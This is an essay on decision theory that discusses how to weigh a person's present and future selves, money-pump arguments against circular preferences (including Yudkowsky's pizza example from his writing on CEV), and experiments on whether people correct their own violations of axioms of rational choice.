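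Suppose a woman is choosing between parenthood and a career that would leave no room for it. Her present self strongly prefers the career, but the self she would become as a mother prefers parenthood:

| | Career | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 10 | 2 |
| Later self | 4 | 9 |
| Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Total with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

The career scores higher if her present self has more than 5/13 of the weight, or about 38%, and parenthood scores higher if her present self has less. Since each option gets a single number, the ranking can't form a cycle.

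Pettigrew wanted all of a person's selves to have some say when their values conflict. If the present self always decided, a person could never choose to outgrow their present values unless those values already favoured doing so. He also rejected letting a person's best self, the one at their intellectual and moral peak, decide. An ideal advisor theorist might reply that the best self is an expert, not a dictator. This reply works only if the best self knows more about what is good for the other selves. If it merely has different tastes, it has no special claim to decide.

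He also considered combining the selves' rankings instead of their utilities. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that, with at least three options, no method of combining rankings into a single consistent ranking can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

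Pettigrew was willing to give up the third condition, because the number of options someone ranks between two others roughly indicates how strongly they prefer one to the other. But two selves could rank five careers in the same order even if one loves police work and hardly cares for the rest, while the other loves all five almost equally. He therefore thought it better to use the utilities where they are available.

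Pettigrew described a couple who meet the first condition for bad reasons, even though the condition looks undeniable. Isaak and Jeremy are choosing between Silvio's and the Thai Garden, and both prefer Silvio's. Isaak would love the Thai Garden's chicken curry, but he is 90% sure that tonight's curry is vegetable. Jeremy is 90% sure that it is chicken, in which case he mildly prefers what Silvio's would be serving. If we average their beliefs and average their utilities, the Thai Garden wins by 4 to 2.5, because their agreement depended on opposite beliefs about the menu. Agreement among a person's selves can mislead in the same way, but this is less of a problem for a rule that consults only fully informed selves, who would all know the menu.

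Pettigrew defended taking a weighted average by arguing that a compromise should be no further than necessary from anyone's view. We can plot each self's utilities as a point on a graph, with the present self at (10, 2) and the later self at (4, 9). The weighted averages are the points on the line between them. For any point off that line, some point on it is closer to both selves. For example, (7.6, 4.8) is closer to both than (5, 3) is. This is a good argument against (5, 3), but it doesn't favour any particular point on the line, and the choice in this example depends on which point we pick. Pettigrew devoted the second half of his book to how to set the weights.

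The table also simplifies Pettigrew's proposal, which scores each option by the selves who would exist if the person chose it. The table counts the later self's low opinion of the career, but the woman may never become that person if she chooses the career. If the career would leave her values as they are, it gets 10 from both selves, while parenthood gets 2 from one and 9 from the other. The career then scores higher however the two selves are weighted.

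Pettigrew's own example is Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation. Conservation is worth 5 to her and always will be if she chooses it. Police work is worth only 3 to her now, but joining the police would lead her to value conformity more, and police work would then be worth 10. Ignoring her past selves, she should join if her present self has less than 5/7 of the weight. Scoring the options this way also seems to give the right answer about Deborah. She will love her child just as much if she waits, so her later selves give her no reason to conceive now, and her present self gives her a strong reason to wait.

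### Whether the numbers are on the same scale

These totals all assume that a point of utility means the same for each self, which was also the difficulty with the two Susans in the parliament. If we multiply the later self's utilities by ten, making the career worth 40 to her and parenthood 90, parenthood's total is higher, at 37.2 to 22, even with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

The difficulty comes from how theorists usually measure utility. They give a person's worst outcome one number and the best outcome a higher one. They then place any other outcome by finding the gamble between best and worst that the person considers equally good. If parenthood is as good as an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, it goes 80% of the way up the scale. But the numbers at the two ends are arbitrary. They could be 0 and 1 or 0 and 1,000, and we couldn't tell from the person's choices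 which pair is right.

One solution is to assign a utility of 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If there are only two options and the selves disagree about which is better, the present self's utilities are 1 and 0 and the later self's are 0 and 1, so the self with more weight gets her preferred option. Pettigrew objected that if someone imagined a new and more horrible way to die, everything else would move up their scale, and a lemon ice cream would be worth more to them.

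John Harsanyi's solution was to imagine being each person in each situation and rank the results. Pettigrew thought people may be unable to do this with the future selves they find hardest to understand, and those are the selves that matter in a decision like whether to have a child. If Paul is right, nobody can do it before becoming a parent.

Another idea is to line up the scales using things that the person values equally before and after the change. Aneri might say that joining the police hasn't changed how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, but a complete outcome includes her job as well as her ice cream, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she used to. She can say only that the gap between chocolate and vanilla is the same as before, which fixes the size of a unit but not where zero is. Pettigrew needs both, because on his proposal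 different options can involve different selves. If we added 100 to the utilities of Aneri's police self, joining the police would look much better, while conservation's score would stay the same.

His own solution uses gaps differently, to measure how much a value has changed. Aneri may judge that the value she places on being an officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen by as much as the old gap between being an officer with chocolate and being one with vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to fix both the size of a point and the zero. In the parenthood example, the woman used to value the career 8 points more than parenthood. If she later judges that parenthood has risen by seven eighths of that gap and the career has fallen by three quarters of it, then on the old scale parenthood has gone from 2 to 9 and the career from 10 to 4.

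This is probably the best of these methods, but it depends on remembering how strongly one used to want something, and the man of forty who was in love at sixteen may misremember that. The woman also has to choose before she becomes the person who could make the comparison. She could ask other parents how much their values changed, but she would have to assume that their points are the same size as hers.

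### A parliament of changing selves

A parliament of selves, like the one in the 2013 article on personal CEV, might avoid the problem of scales by letting the selves bargain. When Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliamentary model as a way of dealing with uncertainty about which moral theory is right, he called it a metaphor and admitted that it left a good deal open. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, filled in some of the details:

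1. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true.
2. The delegates negotiate. They believe that a lottery will follow in which each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes.
3. They vote, and the option with the most votes simply wins.

The imaginary lottery gives everyone a reason to bargain, because even a small group might win. Under an ordinary majority vote, a group with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. Newberry and Ord drop the lottery at the end so that an option almost everyone opposes can't win by luck.

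Newberry and Ord applied this to Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie. The other 60% is divided among three theories that forbid the pie, one of which, at 10%, also forbids the linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few would have chosen first but none strongly opposes.

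The same thing can happen with selves. Suppose the woman deciding about parenthood could also have a child and work part-time, which is worth 7 to her present self and 8 to her later self. If 60% of the delegates represent her present self, the lottery gives her a 60% chance of the career and a 40% chance of parenthood. It is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to her present self and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 to her later self. Both selves prefer the certainty of the part-time job, so their delegates vote for it. Multiplying the later self's utilities by ten makes no difference, since that self would then compare 80 with 60. Pettigrew's weighted sum, with the same two fixed selves, ranks the career above the part-time job, by 7.6 to 7.4. Newberry and Ord made a similar criticism of choosing between moral theories by a weighted sum, which tends to favour extreme options over compromises.

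However, the deal depends on the lottery. If the woman kept the career when the talks failed, her present self would refuse the part-time job, because she would already have an option worth 10 to her. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses bargaining theory, in which whoever sets up the problem has to specify what happens if talks fail. Someone who uses the model to determine what is good for a person would have to justify that choice.

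Newberry and Ord also rely on the delegates not knowing that the lottery is imaginary. They can stipulate this for moral theories, which have no minds, but it is harder to stipulate for fully informed selves, who would know how the parliament works. If the delegates found out, the larger group would have no reason to compromise.

Majority votes in a parliament can still form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, and Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. If the parliament takes one decision at a time, it may also make a series of choices that every delegate thinks worse than another available series. Deciding everything at once would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord think the decision would then be too complex to give much practical guidance. An ideal advisor theorist who compares whole lives already asks for a decision of that kind.

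### Selves who are hostile to each other

Thomas Cederborg found a more serious problem with bargaining from a lottery. Yudkowsky reported and accepted his objection in a 2023 addition to Arbital. Newberry and Ord saw small groups' ability to win concessions as an advantage, but Cederborg pointed out that it gives great power to anyone who strongly wants what others dread. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to live in a hell that is a hundred times as bad for them as heaven is good. A 1% chance of that hell outweighs a 99% chance of heaven, so the other 99% would give up almost anything to avoid the lottery.

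Cederborg's criticism was about groups of people, but it also applies to one person if some of their possible selves are hostile to the others. Suppose one of Susan's hundred possible selves has come to hate the person she used to be and wants her to suffer. The other 99 agree on a good life for her, and each values that life at 1, a joyless life of penance at 0, and a life of torment at −100. The lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the 99, so they would rather accept the penance. Dropping the lottery at the end doesn't help them, because they bargained as if it were real and have already promised to vote for the penance.

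Most of a person's possible selves probably wouldn't want the others to be miserable. A nun may think that a jazz singer is wasting her life without wanting her to be miserable. But a parliament drawn from thousands of possible lives could easily include someone who hates her former self, and a few such members would be enough to cause a problem.

A weighted sum is much less vulnerable to the hostile Susan. With a weight of 1%, she could impose the life of torment only if she valued it about 10,000 points more than the good life. She gains nothing from the others' fear, because nobody is bargaining. But this protection requires putting all the selves' utilities on a common scale, which the parliament was supposed to make unnecessary.

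Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations should not start from such a lottery. They could start from the life the actual person already leads, though then any self who is content with that life could veto every change. Another possibility is to ignore any wish to see the person's other selves suffer or fail. This doesn't require a prior view about which life is good for Susan, since it excludes wishes based on their content. It would exclude the wish of the Susan who wants her former self to suffer as an end in itself, but not that of a Susan who sincerely believes penance would be good for her.

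## Helping a person whose pizza preferences run in a circle

Pettigrew's weighted sum and the parliaments combine several selves, and neither method can be applied unless each self ranks the options consistently. Fred's preferences about lunch form a cycle, so he could not be one of those selves. Yudkowsky considered someone like this in his Arbital article on CEV, which Thomas Cederborg dates to 2016 in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). This person prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and would choose accordingly between any two slices. No utility function fits these choices. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could help such a person when there may seem to be no coherent volition for an AI to extrapolate, and he suggested four ways.

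He also used pizza to make a different point in the same article. If an AI found that people agreed they didn't want a paperclip-making machine to destroy them but liked different toppings, he wanted the AI to protect them from the machine and leave their pizzas alone. That case is easier, because each person may have a consistent ranking and can order their own pizza. But choosing for themselves doesn't help someone who would prefer a different topping whichever one they ordered.

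### Paying to end up with the same slice

It isn't obvious that anything is wrong with liking toppings in a circle. The usual complaint is that it turns the person into a "money pump". Suppose they are holding a slice of pineapple pizza, and each of their preferences is strong enough to be worth a penny:

1. They prefer onions to pineapple, so they pay a penny to swap.
2. They prefer mushrooms to onions, so they pay another penny.
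3. They prefer pineapple to mushrooms, so they pay a third.

They now have the slice they started with and three cents less, and the seller can begin again. In Yudkowsky's own version, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the person loses only a penny, because they pay for one swap and get the other two free. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* calls trading like this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy, such as keeping the slice, would have left them strictly better off.

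Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tells a similar story about a job offer in 1955. A dean can offer a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate would give up $500 for the next title up, but would rather be an assistant professor with $6,000 than a full professor with $5,000. These preferences follow Fred's pattern, with $500 in place of $2. After paying three bribes of $20, the candidate has the original offer back and has lost $60.

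The pizza eater might answer that each penny bought something they liked better, so they have made three good bargains. But they would also rather have pineapple and three cents than pineapple alone, so they have lost by their own standards.

### Seeing the offers coming

Someone who knows what the seller is planning can avoid this loss. They know that if they hold mushrooms, they will pay to get the pineapple back. Accepting the mushrooms would therefore leave them with pineapple and three cents poorer, and they would rather have onions and be one cent poorer. So they buy the onions and refuse everything else, having spent a penny on a pizza they prefer to the one they had.

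Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard money pump. He also thinks it would prove little to take money from someone who didn't know the offers in advance, since anyone can lose to a seller who knows more than they do. He therefore designed a pump that works on people who know all the offers and think ahead. In terms of pizza, the person again starts with pineapple, and the seller announces three offers:

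1. For a penny, he will go away and let them keep the pineapple.
2. If they refuse, he will swap the pineapple for mushrooms, free of charge.
3. If they refuse that too, he will swap the pineapple for onions, also free.

The person reasons backwards from the last offer. They would accept the onions, because they prefer onions to pineapple. Refusing the mushrooms would therefore get them onions, which they like less than mushrooms, so they would accept the mushrooms. Refusing to pay would therefore get them mushrooms, and they prefer pineapple to mushrooms by more than a penny. So looking ahead leads them to pay a penny for a slice that they could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers could cost them over a million dollars if small changes in price don't affect their preferences.

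The obvious advice is to decide at the start to refuse everything and then stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. The difficulty comes if the seller reaches the onions, since the person would now like to accept them. Gustafsson distinguishes several ways in which they might hold out, and rejects each:

| How the person keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|
| They refuse the onions although, all things considered, they want them | It is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice |
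| They change their preferences so that pineapple comes first | This concedes that their original preferences were at fault |
| They make themselves unable to accept | People can still break their plans, and tying one's hands is a further option that the seller's scheme didn't include |
| They have a second-order preference for being steadfast | Their overall preferences should already include this |
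| They care about sticking to the plan for its own sake | Having made a plan is not by itself a reason to keep to it |

The reply about caring for the plan's sake is the least convincing. Many people take some pride in doing what they said they would do. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to value doing so for its own sake, but he admits that this restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Ideal advisor theorists who won't call a life of counting blades of grass irrational can hardly call it irrational to care about keeping one's resolutions.

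Changing one's preferences does work, but it would put pineapple first only because the person was holding pineapple when the seller arrived. If they had been holding onions, the same method would have put onions first. Like Francene with her holidays, the person has a reason to get rid of the cycle but no reason to give up one preference rather than another.

### No utility function required

Some writers have gone much further and concluded from arguments like these that any agent either acts as if it were maximising expected utility (the average utility of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities) or wastes resources. The philosopher Elliott Thornley collected statements of this claim in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and argued that no theorem shows it. The well-known theorems prove that if a person's preferences are complete and transitive and meet a few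 other conditions, a utility function can represent them. They don't prove that a person who violates one of the conditions will lose anything.

Thornley was mainly thinking of gaps. Susan's gaps, for example, could lead her from the warm convent to jazz and then to the cold convent, which she likes less than the warm one. As a safeguard, Thornley proposed never choosing an option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, Susan can keep her gaps and leave the warm convent to sing jazz, but she won't go on to the cold convent.

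Gustafsson argues that rational people have no gaps either. He assumes that what someone should choose depends only on the options they still have. When Susan is singing, the warm convent is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational in her choosing the cold one. He thinks her mistake was leaving the warm convent when she knew that someone would later offer her the cold one, even if she was certain she would decline. That seems too strict, because Susan would have to give up singing over an offer she can refuse, while Thornley's rule only requires her to remember where she used to live.

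The pizza eater could also use Thornley's rule against the seller, but would have to act against a preference to do so. By the time the seller offers onions, the eater has turned down mushrooms, which they like better than onions, so under the rule they must refuse the onions and keep the pineapple, even though they prefer onions to pineapple. Susan can follow the rule without going against any preference, since she has none between singing and the cold convent. Money pumps are therefore a fairly good argument against cycles but a weak one against gaps, such as an advisor leaving some pairs of lives unranked.

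### Cycles that survive reflection

Baumann defends Fred but wouldn't defend every cycle. He describes Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, and cares only about taste. Baumann finds Kurt hard to understand and thinks irrationality is the best explanation. Whether the pizza eater resembles Kurt or Fred depends on how their cycle arose. Yudkowsky mentions that experimenters can choose three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Perhaps onions against pineapple makes the person think about sweetness, pineapple against mushrooms about texture, and mushrooms against onions about their breath afterwards. In that case, they care about several things, and more information about the toppings might not break the cycle.

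Other philosophers have described cycles with much more at stake. In "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always has a reason to take the money. But at the highest settings he is in such pain that he would give up his fortune, by then about $10 million, to return to 0. He therefore prefers setting 1 to 0, setting 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

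Quinn thought the man could keep these preferences, but should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though one more step would still look attractive when he reached it. This is resolute choice again, so Gustafsson would reject it. It is still good practical advice, and an advisor could give it without first making the man's preferences consistent. The advisor would still have to say which stopping points are reasonable.

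Larry Temkin (1996) and Stuart Rachels (1998) used pains of different durations to argue that "better than" might not be transitive. Suppose someone faces a year of torture. Two years of very slightly milder pain would surely be worse, and four years of pain slightly milder again would be worse still. If we continue in this way, and assume that people can live as long as we like, we reach a pain that is no more intense than a mosquito bite but lasts for an enormously long time. If "worse than" is transitive, this must be worse than the year of torture, but many people are convinced that the torture would be worse. Rachels concluded that "better than" is not transitive. Temkin was more cautious, but thought that keeping transitivity would mean giving up other beliefs that we hold just as firmly.

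The main reply is that these arguments resemble the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if we remove enough, no heap remains. Because these harmless-looking steps together imply that a single grain is a heap, we conclude that one of them is mistaken or has no clear answer, although we can't say which.

An example from Gustafsson supports this reply in Quinn's case. In it, someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. Gustafsson points out that they can still tell the first two cups apart indirectly, since only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three. The self-torturer can do the same. If some higher setting feels noticeably worse than setting 0 but not noticeably worse than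 setting 1, then going from 0 to 1 has made a difference, and he can ask whether that difference is worth $10,000.

The reply is weaker against Temkin and Rachels, because anyone can tell one year from two. A defender of transitivity has to claim that at some point a slight reduction in pain isn't worth doubling its duration, or that the endless mosquito bite is worse than torture. The second claim is less absurd than it sounds, since nobody has much idea what a million years of anything would be like. But Temkin and Rachels had thought about these comparisons for years and still found each of them convincing, so an ideal advisor theorist can't assume that knowing more and thinking harder would remove every cycle.

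### The four ways of helping

Yudkowsky's suggestions for the pizza eater don't require anyone to settle whether their preferences are irrational. The simplest is to offer all three toppings at once and serve whichever they pick. This assumes that they can pick one for a reason that their preferences between pairs don't reveal, since those preferences don't determine the answer. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, notes that if people are allowed to choose an option only when they like no other available option better, someone with a cycle isn't allowed to choose anything. Gustafsson considers a more lenient rule, on which an option is acceptable unless some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. Onions beat pineapple, but pineapple beats mushrooms and onions don't, so pineapple is acceptable, and so are the other two by the same reasoning.

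Suppose the person picks pineapple anyway, and the cook then finds that there are no mushrooms left. Between the two remaining toppings, the person prefers onions. The helper has to decide whether to serve the pizza they chose from three toppings or the one they would choose from two, though with a pizza the helper can just ask again. In Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, adding a third option also seems to have changed how students compared the other two.

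Yudkowsky also suggests measuring how much the person would enjoy each pizza, from the neurotransmitters in their brain, and serving the most enjoyable. If enjoyment can be measured on a single scale, this always ranks the pizzas, apart from ties. It would be a good way to help Kurt, who cares only about taste and must be wrong about at least one of his comparisons. But it replaces what people prefer with what gives them pleasure, and so changes the theory of what is good for them. Yudkowsky himself wouldn't always go by pleasure, since his examples of unhelpful behaviour include giving pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best to them.

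Perhaps enjoyment should only decide between toppings in the cycle. Even then, it can overrule more of the person's preferences than necessary. Any ranking of the three toppings goes against at least one of these preferences. Suppose the person would enjoy pineapple at 8 out of 10, onions at 6 and mushrooms at 5. Ranking the toppings in that order goes against two preferences, for onions over pineapple and for mushrooms over onions. The person may also have a good reason for a preference, such as not wanting to smell of onions, that a measurement of pleasure during the meal would miss.

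Yudkowsky also suggested letting people choose their own toppings and concentrating on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. This relies on a consistent part of their preferences, since they prefer any safe pizza to any poisoned one. It also fits his explanation of "coherent" in CEV, which was that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated person. Where the person could settle on any of several answers, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not decide for them.

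This is the most modest way of helping and probably the best for pizza, but it doesn't rank the toppings at all. It also assumes that the helper can stay out of the choice, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a waiter describes the toppings two at a time and carries the winner forward:

| First pair | Winner | Compared with | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple and mushrooms | Pineapple | Onions | Onions |
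| Onions and mushrooms | Mushrooms | Pineapple | Pineapple |
| Onions and pineapple | Onions | Mushrooms | Mushrooms |

The person makes every choice freely, but the order in which the waiter offers the pizzas determines which one they get. A helper who wants to stay neutral should at least show them the whole menu. An AI that has to order the pizza before the person arrives can't stay neutral, because it has to choose the toppings.

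Yudkowsky's remaining suggestion is to work out what the person would ask for if they learned about circular preferences and discovered that they had them. This is the only one of the four suggestions that relies on an informed version of the person, so it is the closest to an ideal advisor theory. It assumes that learning about the cycle would lead the person to one particular request. Whether people correct the inconsistencies they notice in themselves is a question for experiments, but even if they do, the result may depend on the explanation. Someone who hears about the money pump may want to be rid of the cycle, while someone who hears about Fred may decide to keep it. If the explanation ends with the seller offering onions for pineapple, the person may give up that preference just because they were thinking about it last.

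Yudkowsky anticipated this and said that if the request varied wildly with the explanation, he would go back to one of the other three methods. But he didn't say which, and they can lead to different pizzas. The person might pick pineapple from the full menu, enjoy mushrooms most, and choose onions because of the order in which the waiter described the toppings. We could ask an informed version of the person which method to use, but their answer might depend on how we explained the methods.

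### From toppings to careers

Yudkowsky is right that someone can be helped without having a utility function. We can bring the pizza eater a safe pizza with a topping they like, and it would be absurd to let them go hungry because their preferences run in a circle. He also lists giving them green peppers, the helper's own favourite, as unhelpful. The cycle doesn't cast doubt on this, because they prefer all three other toppings to green peppers. But an ideal advisor theorist wants to know what is best for a person. Yudkowsky's methods find only an acceptable topping, which the person can swap for another tomorrow.

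In Sandmann's example, Sophie has to choose her main subject at university. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. Nobody can pump money out of her, because she makes only one choice, not a series of trades. Gustafsson would say that this doesn't matter, since whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. That may be a fair reason to call Sophie's preferences irrational, but it doesn't help her choose a subject.

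Sandmann thinks Sophie's problem is that she can't justify any choice to herself. Whichever subject she picks, she would rather study another. She could ignore philosophy and choose political science because she prefers it to physics, but then she would be leaving out something she considers important. He describes several ways in which she might get out of this:

- She might lower her standard and stop looking for a subject that beats every other.
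- She might find a further option, such as mathematics, that she prefers to all three.
- She might see an existing option differently. If she learned that philosophy students can take courses on quantum theory, she might come to prefer philosophy to physics, and then it would beat both of the others.

An informed advisor could help Sophie a great deal by telling her about the mathematics department and the courses on quantum theory, because these discoveries add to her options or improve one of them. Telling her only that her preferences form a cycle doesn't help. If she has considered everything and the cycle remains, Sandmann calls her solidly undecided, and an advisor with the same preferences would be undecided too.

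The four ways of helping also become less reliable as the choice gets bigger. If Sophie picks physics from the full list, she can't choose again every evening to see whether the pick was a fluke. By measuring her enjoyment, she could find out which subject is the most fun, but she may care more about understanding the world or being useful. Explaining the cycle might take months of conversation about what she wants from life, and those conversations could change her preferences in ways that depend on who she talks to. An advisor can keep several subjects open for a while, for instance by suggesting courses that count towards more than one, but the university will eventually ask her to choose.

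Keeping people safe while they choose for themselves carries over best. If Sophie prefers all three subjects to leaving university with large debts and no degree, an advisor can steer her away from that outcome without knowing which subject is best for her. This works because the bad outcome lies outside her cycle. It doesn't protect the self-torturer, whose cycle runs from a comfortable life to an agonising one through a thousand steps that each look like an improvement. An advisor who let him choose freely every week and intervened only when a single step looked dangerous would never stop him.

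## Whether people who see their own inconsistency correct it

One of Yudkowsky's four ways of helping the pizza eater was to work out what they would ask for if they discovered their preferences were circular. Experimenters can show ordinary people, though not fully informed selves, that their choices break a rule of rational choice, and then see whether they change the choices, reject the rule or do neither.

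### Arguments for and against a rule

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). The axiom was the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended. It says that if two options would have the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should make no difference to which one you choose. The economist Maurice Allais had devised a pair of choices in which many people break the principle. In a well-known version, someone draws one of 100 tickets:

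| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice: D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so on Savage's principle we can ignore them. On the other tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. But many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because they will probably win nothing with either C or D and might as well try for the larger prize. Savage himself chose this way when Allais gave him such a problem in Paris in 1952. He later reversed one of these choices and said he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original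 choices were reasonable.

Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of the problem. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, few had changed their minds, and breaking the principle was still the most common response. The choices were hypothetical, though, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

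Economists have since repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the principle, and 32 of them followed it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it at first broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number breaking it went from 60 to 61. We therefore can't assume that people who think about an inconsistency will remove it. An informed self would know both arguments, but that doesn't tell us which one it would accept.

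People may be more willing to give up circular preferences. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon talked to people about their choices that broke various rules, and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite his work as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. They add that the early studies used small samples and weak incentives, and that the experimenters often guided people through the revisions. Someone discussing their mistakes with an expert on decision-making may change an answer out of embarrassment.

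### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this pressure by having people choose the rules themselves. They studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, in sessions of about an hour:

1. The students decided which rules they wanted to follow. A diagram of each rule used coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. If a student picked transitivity and it later counted for payment, they would choose between A and B and between B and C, and the rule would settle the choice between A and C. Students who did not pick it would make that choice themselves.
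2. The students made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the lotteries from earlier experiments in which people had often broken the rules.
3. Whenever a student's choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, both appeared side by side on the screen. The student could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

To test whether students would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer C to A. Only 11% of the students picked this, while 83% picked transitivity.

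Wanting to follow a rule did not make students better at following it. Of those who picked transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. Across all six rules in the experiment, students broke the ones they had picked 30% of the time and the ones they had not picked 24% of the time, which is not a significant difference. When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

| | Transitivity | The other five rules | Opposite of transitivity |
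|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conflicts | 41 | 427 | 22 |
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 45% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 13% | 50% |
| Left the conflict alone | 17% | 39% | 23% |
| Did both, or made changes that left a conflict | 12% | 3% | 27% |

How often students changed their choices varied a great deal across the other five rules. They did so in 79% of conflicts with a rule about giving the same answer whenever the same question comes up, but in only 29% of conflicts with a rule against taking a lottery that offers worse chances of a good prize.

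The results for transitivity look encouraging for anyone who expects an informed self to have no cyclic preferences. Students resolved 27 conflicts between their choices and the rule by changing their choices, and only two by dropping the rule. None rearranged their choices to fit the opposite rule, so they weren't simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

But 41 conflicts are not many, and they all came from students who had already said they wanted to be transitive. About 19 of the 110 students did not pick transitivity, so they had no conflict with it to resolve. Someone who shared Baumann's view that Fred's preferences are reasonable would probably have been among them. The figures are therefore better evidence about people who accept the rule and break it than about those who doubt it.

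Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people to test the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's principle. This time people changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the axiom, but also in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Pressure to agree or inattention could explain this result.

The 500 people also answered questions that measure whether someone stops to check an intuitive but wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. We would expect the opposite pattern if more reflective people generally moved towards the axioms. These results are a reason not to assume that better reasoning always leads people to conform to the axioms, though they don't show that more reflective people would also give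 up transitivity, which is a much simpler rule.

### Slips and reasons

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the Ohio data, giving equal weight to each rule a student had picked and broken, however often the student had broken it. For each rule, they asked whether students were more likely to change their choices to fit it than to fit its opposite. They found good evidence of this for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that if you choose something from three options, you should still choose it when one of the others is no longer available.

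They then tested the rule about dropping an option on 451 new participants online. Among people who had picked the rule and broken it, the average person corrected 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the average person corrected 71% of their violations of the rule this way. Online, 51% of people had also picked the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them weren't reading closely.

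The result for transitivity survived the reanalysis, but Bayle and colleagues noticed that in two of the three sets of lotteries used to test it, one option was clearly better than the others, with a higher average payoff and less risk of a bad result. Students whose choices formed a cycle in those sets had probably not been paying attention. They were understandably glad to correct themselves, just as Ahmed would be glad to hear that he had subtracted wrongly and could leave later for his train. Fred's cycle doesn't come from a slip, so it may be harder to correct.

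In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, a person who took the lottery with the better odds ran a 20% risk of winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. Someone who hates such regret might take the worse lottery on purpose. The same feeling can produce a cycle of preferences among Bar-Hillel and Margalit's three gambles, even though their payoffs are identical.

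Herweg and colleagues also changed the procedure. They left out the opposite rules, because a sensible rule may look more attractive next to an absurd one. They let everyone revise, including people who had not wanted the rule or had not broken it, and showed them all the choices relevant to a rule at once. They classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person went on breaking the rule and did not accept it.

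About 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify as intentional or mistaken were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule, including transitivity, except the one against taking the worse lottery. They could also classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one rule intentionally.

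The 70% figure excludes people who still accepted a rule at the end but went on breaking it, so it doesn't mean that 70% of all violations were deliberate. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people would abandon their cycles if they noticed them. The two experiments are fairly consistent if the students in Ohio were mostly correcting slips, while many people in the later experiment cared about regret and saw no reason to stop. An informed self might still hate regret, even though it would make no slips.

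### Thinking again without a rule

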